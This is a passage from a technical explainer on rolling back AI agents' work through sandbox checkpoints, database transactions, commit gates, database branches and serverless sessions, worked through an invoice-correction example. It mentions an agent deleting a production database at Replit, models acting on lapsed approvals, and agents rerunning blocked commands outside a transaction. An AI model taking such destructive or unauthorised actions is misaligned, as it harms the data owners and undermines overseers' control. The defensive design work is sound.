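| Firecracker with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CubeSandbox, a microVM sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
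| E2B, a microVM sandbox | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| File copy, then replay of past commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

The checkpoint column overstates the delay an agent would notice. When the CRIU method also ran its checkpoints while the agent waited for the model, the average delay fell from 568 to 91 milliseconds. Much of DeltaBox's advantage over that method therefore comes from running checkpoints during this wait, which Crab also does. Restore delays are harder to reduce this way, because the agent can't continue until its state is back. Most of E2B's restore time was spent waiting for the agent inside the resumed machine to respond.

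Over a whole search, DeltaBox added 1% to 2% to the time spent on the model and its actions. E2B added 64% to 86%, and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%. For someone who rolls back the billing task once, the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds hardly matters, and a whole-machine snapshot has the advantage of including files outside the project.

The density tests are hard to compare. Dong and colleagues created up to 64 copies from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and the copies shared most of their memory. Wu and colleagues ran 96 separate sandboxes doing different tasks, with little memory to share. By default, DeltaBox starts a CRIU dump at every checkpoint, so running many independent DeltaBox sandboxes on one server might cause the same disk contention that slowed full checkpoints in the Crab tests. The dumps run in the background, but a restore that depends on one has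 to wait for it to finish.

Each group also tested its own system on tasks and hardware it chose. Dong and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, and it seems possible to combine them by using Crab's monitor to determine when to save a checkpoint and DeltaBox's methods to save it.

### The test server and the invoice database

Crab could restore the billing task to its state just after step 2, with the edited script on disk and the test server running with its cache. A virtual-machine snapshot with a matching disk copy could do the same. DeltaBox could too, using its CRIU dump, as long as the server's files are in the managed repository.

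These checkpoints can also copy the API key from step 6. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, its memory holds the key as part of the conversation, and a process dump or virtual-machine snapshot writes the key to disk. File checkpoints need protection too. Inspect encrypts its default backups, but its alternative archive format stores the captured files as plain text.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in step 3, and the operator restores the sandbox to just after step 2. The 200 changed amounts and the new column remain in the remote database. If the restored cache still holds the old amounts, the test server will show totals that disagree with the database until someone clears the cache or restores the database to the same point.

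## Database transactions and their exceptions

A sandbox checkpoint doesn't cover the invoice database, but PostgreSQL can undo the update in step 3 if the agent made it in a transaction that hasn't been committed yet. A transaction is a group of commands that the database commits or rolls back together.

### Atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability

Database designers describe a transaction's guarantees with four properties, whose initials spell ACID. Atomicity means that either all of the transaction's changes take effect or none do. If the server loses power after a transaction has changed 120 of 200 invoices, all 200 have their old amounts when it restarts.

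Consistency means that a transaction takes the database from one valid state to another. A course by the PostgreSQL vendor Postgres Professional defines validity by "integrity constraints and application semantics". Constraints are declared rules that the database checks, for example that no amount is negative and every invoice belongs to an existing customer. Application semantics cover whatever else the business requires of a correct invoice, and the database can't check those requirements unless someone declares them as rules.

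Isolation limits how much simultaneous transactions affect each other. At the strictest level, serializable, the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Suppose a customer may receive at most $100 in credits, and two agents each check the total, find that it is zero and add $60. If they had run one after the other, the second would have found $60 and stopped. At the next level down, repeatable read, both transactions commit and the customer has $120. At the serializable level, according to the PostgreSQL manual, the database rolls one transaction back with an error, and that agent has to start it again.

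PostgreSQL's default level, read committed, is weaker still. Each command can read changes that other transactions committed before it began, so the same query run twice in one transaction can return different results. But no level in PostgreSQL lets one session read another's uncommitted changes.

Durability means that once the database has reported a commit, the changes survive a crash. By default, PostgreSQL writes the changes to a log on disk before it reports the commit.

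### Correcting the invoices in PostgreSQL

Suppose the invoice table has 5,000 rows, and the agent has to subtract a $40 overcharge from 200 of them. It adds the "corrected on" column and sets a savepoint, which PostgreSQL's *SAVEPOINT* page describes as a mark inside a transaction. It then omits the condition that selects the 200 invoices and subtracts $40 from all 5,000. The agent can roll back to the savepoint, which undoes the subtraction but keeps the new column.

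| Command | The agent's session | Another session that queries the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| `BEGIN` | The transaction starts | Gets the old amounts |
| `ALTER TABLE`, to add the column | The column exists but is empty | Waits |
| `SAVEPOINT before_update` | No change to the data | Waits |
| `UPDATE` without the condition | All 5,000 amounts are $40 lower | Waits |
| `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_update` | The old amounts are back, and the column remains | Waits |
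| `UPDATE` with the condition | 200 amounts are $40 lower | Waits |
| `COMMIT` | The changes are permanent | Gets the new column and the 200 corrected amounts |

The other session waits because adding a column takes a lock that blocks even reads, and PostgreSQL holds that lock until the transaction ends. If the agent had added the column in an earlier transaction, other sessions could have read the old amounts until the final commit, and only sessions changing the same rows would have had to wait. The two changes would no longer be atomic, but the worst outcome would be an unused column, which seems acceptable if it keeps the table readable.

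A savepoint stays valid after a rollback to it, so the agent can make several attempts. After any error, PostgreSQL rejects every further command in the transaction until the session rolls back, so without a savepoint, a misspelled column name would make the agent lose all its work since `BEGIN`. Agents that reuse one name for all their savepoints need some care because, according to the PostgreSQL manual, the older savepoint still exists but a rollback goes to the newer one until the session releases it.

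### Row versions and slow transactions

PostgreSQL can show two sessions different amounts for the same invoice because an update writes a new version of the row and keeps the old one. This method is called multiversion concurrency control (MVCC). Each version carries the ID of the transaction that created it and, later, the ID of the one that replaced it.

When an agent changes invoice 17 from $440 to $400, PostgreSQL adds a new version of the row. Every query uses a snapshot, which records the transactions that had committed when PostgreSQL took it. Until the agent commits, other sessions still see $440. To roll back, PostgreSQL marks the transaction as aborted, and later queries skip its versions. Changes made after a savepoint get their own ID, so PostgreSQL can mark them as aborted without aborting the rest of the transaction.

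The skipped versions still take up space. After the mistaken update and the corrected one, the table could hold 10,200 versions of 5,000 invoices (5,000 original, 5,000 aborted and 200 new). A clean-up process called vacuum removes the surplus, but it must keep any version that an open transaction might still need. PostgreSQL decides which versions to keep based on the oldest open transaction. An agent that changes one row and then leaves its transaction open for an hour can therefore delay the clean-up of busy tables it never used. In *BRANCHBENCH*, a benchmark of databases for agents, Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason transactions are poorly suited to long experiments.

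Locks are the more immediate problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, contrasts database transactions that finish in microseconds with model calls that take seconds to minutes. The billing agent sends five more commands after `ALTER TABLE`. If it waits 3 seconds for the model before each one, about as long as agents did in the Crab tests, nobody else can read the invoices for about 15 seconds. If it stops to ask a manager for approval, the table stays locked until the manager answers.

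*CoAgent* argues that neither of the two standard forms of concurrency control suits agents. Under locking, other agents wait for minutes, and deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other, become routine. Optimistic control uses no locks and checks before the commit whether any data the transaction read has changed. If it has, the transaction restarts and all the model's work is lost. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, which makes conflicts more likely under both methods.

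The billing task can use a form of optimistic control that repeats less work. The agent can read the invoices and calculate the new amounts with no transaction open. A short script then updates each invoice only if it still has the amount the agent read. If a colleague has changed invoice 17 in the meantime, the script skips it, and the agent reconsiders one invoice instead of 200. This works because each correction depends only on its own row. For a decision based on a customer's total credits, the check would have to cover every row in the total. The operator can also have PostgreSQL end any session that sits idle in a transaction for too long, which rolls the transaction back.

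### What a rollback leaves behind

Even within one database, a rollback doesn't undo everything. Many tables number their rows from a sequence, a counter that gives each caller the next value. According to the PostgreSQL manual, changes to a sequence are immediately visible to other transactions, and PostgreSQL doesn't reverse them if the transaction that made them aborts. If the agent creates 200 credit notes numbered 1001 to 1200 and rolls back, the next credit note gets number 1201. This design keeps transactions from having to wait for numbers, and the PostgreSQL page on sequence functions has a warning about the resulting gaps. A company that needs unbroken numbering has to assign numbers some other way.

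Resetting a counter is more dangerous. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a rollback doesn't undo `setval` either, which changes a sequence's current value. If an agent sets the invoice counter back to 1 and then rolls back, the counter stays at 1, and new invoices may fail because their numbers already exist. A crash, however, can undo a change to the counter. According to a PostgreSQL documentation change, a sequence value isn't guaranteed to be permanent until the transaction commits. So a number that the agent has already put in an email could go to a different invoice after a restart.

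Rolling back to a savepoint also doesn't restore the position of an open cursor, which lets a program fetch a query's results in batches. In an example on PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT* page, a session fetches the first row, rolls back to a savepoint set before the fetch, and then gets the second row. If an agent fetches invoices 1 to 50, updates them wrongly, rolls back and fetches again, it gets invoices 51 to 100. The first 50 stay uncorrected unless the agent moves the cursor back.

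PostgreSQL refuses to run some commands inside a transaction block, including `DROP DATABASE`, `CREATE DATABASE`, `VACUUM` and `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which builds an index while other sessions keep writing to the table. The error reveals the problem, but an agent may respond by rerunning the command outside the transaction, where it can't roll back the result. Only permissions and backups protect against a mistaken `DROP DATABASE`. `DROP TABLE` can run inside a transaction and be rolled back.

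According to its manual, MySQL, another widely used database, commits any open transaction before it runs `DROP TABLE`, `ALTER TABLE` and many other schema changes. It commits again after most of them. If the agent ran its seven commands in MySQL, `ALTER TABLE` would end the transaction and MySQL would return to its default autocommit mode, in which each command commits as soon as it finishes. The savepoint would have no effect, and the mistaken `UPDATE` would be permanent. `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT` would then fail because no savepoint exists. If the agent overlooked this error and ran the corrected `UPDATE`, the 200 overcharged invoices would lose $40 a second time, and all 5,000 invoices would be $40 too low.

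MySQL has several more traps of this kind:

- `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which empties a table, commits implicitly, as do commands that create users or grant permissions.
- Creating a temporary table doesn't commit the transaction, but the table survives a rollback.
- Transactions can't be nested, so a script that contains its own `START TRANSACTION` commits whatever the harness had left open on the same connection.

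MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* gives the same general rule for schema changes in that database, which is descended from MySQL. An operator who moves an agent from PostgreSQL to MySQL or MariaDB should test its rollback again, because the same SQL may roll back differently.

A rollback also covers only one connection. If an agent has a transaction open and runs a Python script that connects to the database separately, the script commits its work independently. PostgreSQL queries can also reach other databases. A command sent through the dblink extension normally commits on the other server immediately, so a local rollback doesn't undo it. A newer extension, postgres_fdw, links the remote transaction to the local one, but in versions before 19, an agent can still change remote rows from a transaction marked as read-only. The version 19 release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026)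 list a fix that passes the read-only status to the remote session.

PostgreSQL's `COPY` command can send a table's rows to a program on the database server. If that program emails them, a rollback can't recall the email. Only administrators and accounts with a special permission can use this feature, and an agent's account shouldn't have that access. A rollback also doesn't cancel a refund request that the agent sends to the payment provider between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT`. Including such services in a transaction requires other techniques.

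### Valid updates to the wrong invoices

Suppose the billing error affected March invoices, but the agent updates 200 invoices from May. The new amounts are all positive, every invoice still belongs to a real customer, and the dates are valid, so PostgreSQL commits the change and protects it against crashes as it would a correct one. The customers who overpaid in March get nothing, and 200 others get money they aren't owed.

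The company could add its own checks. A rule that exactly 200 rows must change would have caught the update without a condition, but this update satisfies it, and also satisfies a rule that the total reduction must be $8,000. Comparing the invoice numbers with a list of the faulty bills would catch the error, as long as the list didn't come from the agent's own query. In general, a check on intent is more reliable the less it depends on the reasoning that produced the change.

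An update can also be right when the agent plans it and wrong by the time it commits. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe an agent that orders supplies after checking the stock, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. While the agent is working, the issuer revokes the certificate. The database can still execute the purchase correctly at the serializable level, because that level governs only the database's own reads and writes, and the certificate is held elsewhere. Comparing the certificate file with the copy the agent read wouldn't detect the revocation either, since revocation doesn't change the file.

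### The Agentic Transaction proposal

A language model might notice an error such as an agent picking the wrong month. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose extending the four ACID properties to cover this kind of judgement. They built ACID-Agent, which analyses data in a series of units. In each unit, the agent explores the data with read-only code, writes and runs code for the next step, and validates the result. If validation succeeds, later units can use the unit's files and findings. If it fails, the system discards them and retries the unit at most twice.

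The validation uses execution errors, a model's review of the work, and a measure of the model's confidence. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (pieces of text) in the output. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. The system calculates this for a piece of code with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes too little difference, the system treats the code as poorly supported and retries. The large models that write the code don't provide their token probabilities, so the system uses those of a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B.

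The proposal keeps the names of the four properties but changes what they promise.

| Property | Database guarantee | Agentic version | What stays exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes take effect, or none | If a required step or check fails, the system rolls back or compensates for recoverable effects | Discarding a failed unit's files, though a model helps decide which units failed |
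| Consistency | Declared constraints hold | The result fits the task and the evidence | Tests for execution errors; the rest is a model's judgement |
| Isolation | At serializable, the result matches a one-at-a-time order | Agents don't cause each other "semantically invalid interference" | Separate workspaces, though a model may choose how agents share and merge work |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Results, evidence and recovery data outlast the model's context | Stored logs and file versions, if the storage is durable; a model edits the memory built from them |

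Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. With GLM-5.2, ACID-Agent scored 77.4% and Claude Code 74.2%, but ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task. On the environmental tasks, letting failed attempts change the workspace and memory cut ACID-Agent's score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

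That last result is good evidence that discarding failed work helps an agent reach the right answer, but the tests measured the quality of answers. Sun and colleagues didn't crash the system halfway through a commit or have two agents update the same record, which is how an engineer would test atomicity, durability and isolation. Their consistency test measured how much scores varied between three runs of the same task, so an agent that made the same mistake every time could still appear consistent.

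A model's confidence is also a weak substitute for a database constraint. A misleading column label found during exploration could make the model more confident in the May invoices. Still, no database constraint would have stopped that update, and a fallible check on intent is better than none. An operator who reads "ACID-compliant" may wrongly expect the guarantees of PostgreSQL. It seems best to keep the database's exact rules and let a model block a commit, but never override a failed constraint.

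### Who is allowed to commit

The agent that chose the May invoices treats them as the right ones, so if it also decides when to commit, it will commit the transaction instead of rolling it back. Rollback then protects the company only from mistakes that the agent itself detects. For rollback to be an independent safeguard, someone or something else must have the authority to commit.

In a simple arrangement, the harness holds the database connection, passes on the agent's commands and sends `COMMIT` itself once its checks succeed. It has to filter out more than the word "COMMIT", because `END` also commits in PostgreSQL and `ALTER TABLE` commits implicitly in MySQL. The agent also must not have a database password, or it could open a second connection and commit there. If the checks include a person's approval, the transaction holds its locks while that person decides, blocking other transactions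 that need them.

A staging table avoids most of these problems. The agent's account can read the invoices but write only to a table of proposed changes, which lists each invoice number with its old and new amounts. After the review, a separate program with its own account applies the proposals in one short transaction. The same transaction should copy the old amounts to a history table, so that no invoice changes without a saved copy. The copy is necessary because `ROLLBACK` can't reverse a committed transaction, and ordinary queries can't reach the old row versions, which vacuum eventually deletes.

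An approval has to match what the program finally commits. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 cases the approval didn't cover the action the agent carried out, and in 5 it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The paper also reports tests of five models whose instructions stated the authorisation rule. When they received timely notice that an approval had lapsed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two models avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. This is a strong reason for the service to check the approval at the moment of the commit rather than rely on the agent to check again.

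A gate designed by He and Yu does this for databases. It records everything the agent was shown, makes the proposed change immutable, and locks or otherwise protects the relevant facts until the commit is durable. In strict mode, the gate rejects the proposal if any of those facts has since changed. A more lenient mode accepts it if it is still permissible under the current facts and policy. This avoids repeating the model's work but no longer shows that the agent's reasoning was sound. Their prototype stopped every error they introduced in 28 test sequences and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

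The delay is negligible, but the gate depends on outside services keeping a certificate or approval unchanged during the commit, and many services can't do this. It also checks only the conditions that someone has written into it. For the billing task, the most useful condition is probably the simplest, that each proposed invoice appears on the independent list of March overcharges.

Before approving the proposals, the company may want to run the billing script on the corrected amounts. A staging table makes this awkward because the script reads the real invoices. The company could run the script inside an open transaction, but the transaction would hold locks while it stayed open. Savepoints would let the agent try one correction, roll it back and try another, but Ang and colleagues point out that a transaction can't keep both versions side by side for comparison. Keeping both requires a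 database that can branch.

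## Database branches

A database branch gives the agent its own writable version of the invoices, which can stay open for days without locking the live table. The agent can try a different correction to the amounts on each of two branches and run the billing script against both. Ang and colleagues, who built the BranchBench benchmark, define a branch as a named, isolated database state that starts from a parent, accepts its own changes and shares as much unchanged data with the parent as possible.

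A database branch isolates changes until someone deletes it, and anyone with access can connect to it by name. An open transaction also isolates changes, but it ends when its connection closes, and no other session can see its work. A replica is a second copy of a database that continuously repeats the original's changes, usually to share the load or take over after a failure. It normally accepts no writes of its own, and if an agent drops a table in the original, the replica drops it too. An earlier backup still contains the table, but someone has to restore the backup before anyone can query it. Backups are still needed alongside branches, because a branch usually shares storage with its parent, and a failure of that storage could destroy both.

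### Copying storage blocks

Xata and Tiger Data, two PostgreSQL services, apply copy-on-write in the storage system beneath the database. Each branch has an index that maps block numbers to stored blocks, and at first every entry points to a block shared with the parent. Each branch also has its own PostgreSQL server.

Suppose the agent changes invoice 17 from $440 to $400 on its branch. The branch's PostgreSQL server writes the page that contains the new row version. The storage system leaves the shared block unchanged, writes a changed copy and points the branch's index at that copy. When someone reads invoice 17 on the branch, PostgreSQL requests the same block number as before, and the index leads to the copy with $400, while the live database's index still leads to the original block with $440. Blocks in such systems are 4 to 64 KB, so a change of a few bytes can copy 64 KB.

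Creating the index is quick, but the service then has to start a database server for the branch, which takes longer. PostgreSQL 18 can make a similar clone by itself on a filesystem that supports copy-on-write, but nobody else can be connected to the source database while it is being cloned. This is a problem if customers use the database all day.

### Replaying the write-ahead log

Neon, another PostgreSQL service, builds branches from the write-ahead log, in which PostgreSQL records changes so that it can recover from a crash. Neon's database servers send this log to separate storage servers, which rebuild pages from it on request. To create a branch, Neon marks a position in the log. The branch and its parent share all entries up to that position, and each adds its own after it.

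If the company creates a branch at position 1,000, the agent's change to invoice 17 might become entry 1,001 in the branch's log, while a colleague's edit to another invoice becomes entry 1,001 in the live log. When someone later reads invoice 17 on the branch, the branch's database server looks in its memory for the page containing the invoice. If the page isn't there, the storage server takes an older copy, applies the shared entries for that page and then the branch's entries, but not the colleague's, and returns a page with $400.

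A read that misses the cache can be slow, because it crosses a network and may require many log entries. Neon also has to keep old entries as long as any branch depends on them, so a forgotten branch can take up a lot of storage.

### Trees of hashes

Dolt is a database with Git-like version control. It stores its tables in a tree and identifies each node by a hash, a short code calculated from the node's contents. A branch is a pointer to the root of a tree.

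Suppose 5,000 invoices fill 50 leaf nodes of 100 rows each, under a single root. Changing invoice 17 from $440 to $400 on a branch produces a new leaf with a new hash. The root lists the hashes of its leaves, so Dolt also writes a new root. It reuses the other 49 leaves and moves the branch's pointer to the new root. A later read on the branch starts at the new root and finds $400, while a read of the live version starts at the old root and finds $440.

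This structure makes comparisons fast because two nodes with the same hash have the same contents. Dolt can skip the 49 shared leaves and compare only the two that differ. But every read has to follow the tree down from the root, and larger tables have more levels.

### Tagging row versions

PostgreSQL already keeps several versions of a row to isolate transactions, and a branch could in principle reuse them. Ang and colleagues knew of no system that did this when they published BranchBench. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) has since described a preview of a browser database in which a branch is a timestamp. The branch shows the data as it stood at that time, plus its own changes.

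Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, add branches to existing databases by tagging each row version with a range of numbers. Each branch has a read point, and a query on that branch returns only the versions whose range includes it. Suppose invoice 17 starts with one version, $440, tagged 1 to 99. When the agent creates a branch, Chronos might keep the number 1 for the starting state, give 2 to 49 to the branch and leave 50 to 99 for the live data. It copies no rows at this point. After the agent's update, the table contains three versions:

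| Amount of invoice 17 | Range | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $440 | 1 | The saved starting state |
| $400 | 2 to 49 | The agent's branch, which reads at 2 |
| $440 | 50 to 99 | The live data, which reads at 50 |

Each query needs only one extra condition per table, however deep the branch is. But the first change to an inherited row creates up to three versions of it, so writes take more work and storage. In the developers' tests, databases were 1.12 to 1.75 times slower with Chronos than without it. Every program that uses the tables must also go through Chronos, so for the billing task, the company would have to reroute its staff's software as well as the agent.

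Chronos can apply the same ranges to files it stores in a database, so one branch could hold both the edited billing script and the corrected invoices.

### BranchBench

BranchBench tests how well databases handle many branches, using scripted workers in place of agents. At each step, a worker creates a branch, changes its data or schema, runs queries to judge the result, and may then delete the branch. The data describes an invented wholesale company with five warehouses. Ang and colleagues allowed two hours for each of the five workloads.

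| Workload | What the workers do | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Add columns, fill them in and run test queries | 100 | 25 steps | Completed |
| Failure reproduction | Replay parts of a transaction history to find the cause of an error | 10 | Completed | Completed |
| Data cleaning | Try and compare different repairs | 200 | 26 steps | Completed |
| Tree search | Extend the most promising of many partial plans | 1,000 | 33 steps | 170 steps |
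| Simulation | Run 1,000 random trials at once and combine the outcomes | 1,000 | 348 steps | Unfinished, number of steps unknown |

No system completed all five workloads. Neon ran into a limit of 20 active branches, even on its most expensive plan. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that Neon documents this as a soft limit, so some customers may be able to raise it. Tiger Data completed only failure reproduction, and Xata completed none because the company disabled the researchers' access. Ordinary PostgreSQL transactions completed failure reproduction and simulation, because neither workload requires keeping a branch after evaluating it.

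Neon took up to 25 times longer than Dolt to create branches and up to 1,500 times longer to switch between them. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Ang and colleagues conclude that current systems offer either fast branching or fast queries.

Several things weaken that conclusion. Ang and colleagues used Neon's hosted service but ran Dolt on their own server, and they acknowledge in a shorter version of the paper that this wasn't a controlled comparison. Neon's branching times include network requests and the start of a new database server. Hosting can't explain Dolt's slow reads, since the network delay added to Neon's times. But in a separate test, adding branches didn't slow reads on either system as long as only one branch was in use.

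The largest gaps in read speed seem to come mostly from faults in Dolt's query planning. The tests used Doltgres, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt. DoltHub (2026), the company that develops Dolt, wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a 4,000-fold difference. Its *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) explains that Doltgres failed to use an index, so it read all 150,000 rows of a table to find a range of about 100. Fixing this cut the median time from 1,032 milliseconds to 1.58, compared with 1.50 for PostgreSQL. The time for a query from the simulation workload fell from 44 seconds to 4, still 18 times PostgreSQL's. DoltHub attributes much of the remaining gap to how Doltgres reads from disk. In August, DoltHub (2026) reported that Doltgres's average time on a general database benchmark had fallen from 4.4 to 2.6 times PostgreSQL's. These are the vendor's own figures, and they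 don't include a full rerun of BranchBench.

Two research prototypes, Chronos and Git4Data, have since finished all five workloads in their developers' tests. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the second in *Git4Data*. They built it into MatrixOne, a database from the company where most of them work. They ran four of the workloads on about 47 million rows with five workers and 20 steps, so their tree search was much smaller than the original. Git4Data took 36 to 208 seconds for each workload, and Dolt took 410 to 1,939. In the simulation with 1,000 workers, Git4Data finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt was still running after two hours. Ang and colleagues ran their experiments in March 2026, so their finding that no system completes the benchmark is best read as describing the products available then.

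### How often agents create branches

The speed of branching matters only if agents branch often. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans. These figures come from the vendor, and the paper cites only Neon's website for them, without giving the period, the method or the number of users. It also doesn't specify whether they compare totals or averages per user, so they are weak evidence about how a typical agent behaves.

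DAPLab expects agents to create thousands of branches, but says that many current agent workflows still follow a single line of work, as a person would, and that production systems don't yet fully stress branchable databases. The billing task needs perhaps two or three branches, so even a 25-fold difference in creation time would hardly matter. Merging the result is harder, and BranchBench doesn't test it. Its branches all start from one database that nobody else is using.

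### Merging while customers keep writing

If an agent spends two hours correcting invoices on a branch while staff and customers continue to use the live table, replacing the live table with the branch would erase the changes staff and customers made in that time. A three-way merge instead compares each row at the branch point with its current versions on the branch and in the live table.

| Invoice | At the branch point | Agent's branch | Live table | Result |
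|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $440 | $400 | $440 | $400 |
| 18 | $440 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 19 | $440 | $400 | $0 | Conflict |
| 950 | $300 | $300 | $280 | $280 |

Only the agent changed invoice 17, and only a colleague changed invoice 950, so the merge keeps both edits. They both made the same correction to invoice 18. Invoice 19 is a conflict because a colleague cancelled it while the agent was reducing the amount. When there is a conflict, Git4Data can stop the merge, keep the live row or take the branch's row. Taking the branch's row would charge the customer $400 for a cancelled invoice, so a company should probably stop the merge when money is involved.

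Git4Data detects conflicts by row. If a colleague updates the billing address on invoice 17 while the agent changes the invoice's amount on its branch, Git4Data reports a conflict even though the edits are compatible. Keeping either the live row or the branch's row would discard the other edit. Gou and colleagues plan to compare individual cells instead.

More seriously, some incompatible changes produce no conflict. For example, the agent might add a $60 credit on the branch while a colleague adds another $60 credit in the live table. The merge keeps both rows, even though together they exceed the customer's $100 limit. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that changes to separate rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone.

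This kind of merge also ignores what the agent read, because it compares only what each side wrote. If the agent calculated the new amounts from a table of prices and a colleague has since corrected one of those prices, the merge will accept amounts based on the old price. If the faulty billing script kept running during the two hours, the live table will contain new overcharged invoices that the agent never saw, and the merge will keep them unchanged, like any other new rows.

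The new column in step 3 may prevent a merge, because Git4Data requires both tables to have compatible schemas. The company could avoid this by adding the column to the live table before creating the branch.

Merging can be fast, so speed isn't the main obstacle. Git4Data merged 1,000 changed rows into a 100 GB table in 0.35 seconds, whereas the equivalent ordinary SQL commands took 322 seconds.

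When a merge covers several systems, users may see some of the changes before others. Chronos prevents this by first writing the changes where users can't see them. In the earlier example, the live data reads at 50. Chronos would tag the merged $400 with 51 to 99, do the same for the other invoices and the billing script, and wait until every system had saved its part. It would then move the live read point to 52 in a single transaction, making all the changes visible together. If one system failed before then, the live data would stay as it was. Before writing anything, Chronos checks whether either branch has changed since the comparison. If one has, it starts again, so merging into a busy table might take several attempts.

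Neon can't compare or merge branches, according to Gou and colleagues, so a company that uses it would have to test the correction script on a branch and then run it on the live database. As before, the script should skip any invoice whose amount has changed since the agent read it. For 200 independent corrections, this seems simpler than merging, even on databases that support it. The script can also look for invoices that became overcharged in the meantime.

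An agent's work on a branch can slow queries for live customers even if it is never merged. All branches on a Dolt server share its processor and disk, and in Ang and colleagues' test, total read capacity stopped growing at four active branches. Neon gives each branch its own database server, so a heavy query on the agent's branch should have less effect on other users.

### Personal data on a branch

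A branch protects live data from the agent's changes, but it doesn't protect customers' privacy, because it starts with every name, address and invoice in the parent. Deleting the branch doesn't recall rows already sent to the model provider.

Copy-on-write can also keep personal data for longer than the company intends. If the company deletes a customer's record from the live table at their request, a branch created the day before still contains it. Deleting the branch may not be enough, since Ang and colleagues found that Dolt kept the history of deleted branches. A company that has to erase personal data therefore needs to track its branches and find out when the database actually removes old versions.

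Alpha Insights, an anonymous website, describes a Neon option that copies the table structure without any rows. The agent could use such a copy to test whether the new column works, but not to correct 200 real amounts. The company could instead replace names and addresses with invented ones before giving the agent access to the branch. If the database lets users query earlier versions, the agent's account must not have access to them, or the agent might still be able to read the original names and addresses.

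### Separating live and trial data

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists such deletions among the sudden, hard-to-reverse failures of automation. Even a successful restore takes time and can lose any data customers added after the last backup.

If an agent can write only to a branch, a command to delete the database destroys the branch and leaves the live data intact. But this protection depends on the agent's credentials. An agent that works on a branch but also has the live database's password can still delete the live database, for example by connecting to the wrong address.

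Block-level copies make this mistake easier, because copying a whole PostgreSQL server also copies its user accounts. The agent's password for the branch may then work on the live server too. The operator should give the agent an account that exists only on the branch and block its network route to the live server.

In step 3, working on a branch lets the agent make mistakes with the invoices without affecting a customer's bill. This protection doesn't extend to step 4 because the payment provider has no matching branch, so a refund the agent issues while testing on a branch sends real money.

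## Serverless sandboxes

A company that runs the billing agent in its own microVM has to supply the server, start the sandbox and delete it afterwards. In serverless execution, a cloud provider creates the machine on demand, may suspend it when it is idle, and eventually destroys it. The customer usually pays only while the machine is running. Serverless sandboxes often use the same isolation boundaries as other sandboxes, such as a Firecracker microVM, but the machine may disappear between two of the agent's actions or come back with only part of its state.

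### Functions, isolates and sessions

A function service runs a piece of code once for each request and returns the result. AWS Lambda stops a function after 15 minutes (Cui, 2026, *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*). A harness could send each tool call as a separate function call, but the next call might go to a different machine, where a test server the agent started earlier isn't running.

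A language-runtime isolate is a smaller sandbox, a separate area of memory inside one running language engine, such as the JavaScript engine V8. It starts quickly because the provider doesn't have to create a process or a kernel for it. The code can use only what the engine offers, so it usually can't open a shell, install system packages or start a server as a separate program. An isolate would suit a short script that adds up invoice totals, but not the whole billing task.

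A session service keeps one machine for many tool calls. AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs for this purpose on 22 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Each user or agent gets a microVM that can run for hours and keeps its files and memory between commands. AWS runs the hardware, but Cui points out that the customer's software must still decide when to create each machine, track whose it is and clean it up. AgentCore Runtime, another AWS service, also handles these tasks but gives the customer less control over the machine.

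### A billing session on AWS

Suppose the company runs the billing task on Lambda MicroVMs. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* describes hooks, which are pieces of the customer's code that AWS calls when a machine starts, suspends, resumes or terminates. A session would go as follows:

1. Before any session, the company uploads a recipe for the machine. AWS builds it, starts the programs it names, and saves a snapshot of the disk and memory.
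2. The harness requests a machine. AWS restores the snapshot, assigns the machine its own web address and calls the run hook, which prepares it for this session.
3. The harness sends commands to that address, with a token that expires. The agent edits the billing script and starts the test server.
4. The harness waits for a manager's approval. After 15 minutes without incoming traffic, a limit the company chose, AWS calls the suspend hook and saves the memory and disk. The company now pays for storage but not for computing.
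5. The manager approves, and the harness sends the next command. AWS holds the command while it restores the machine and the resume hook renews connections and credentials, then delivers it.
6. The harness ends the session. AWS calls the terminate hook and deletes the machine, which nobody can restart.

The machine can exist for at most eight hours, including time spent suspended. If the task starts at 5 pm and the manager approves the next step at 9 am, AWS will have deleted the machine by 1 am, along with the edited script and the test server. The harness has to copy any work worth keeping to other storage before then.

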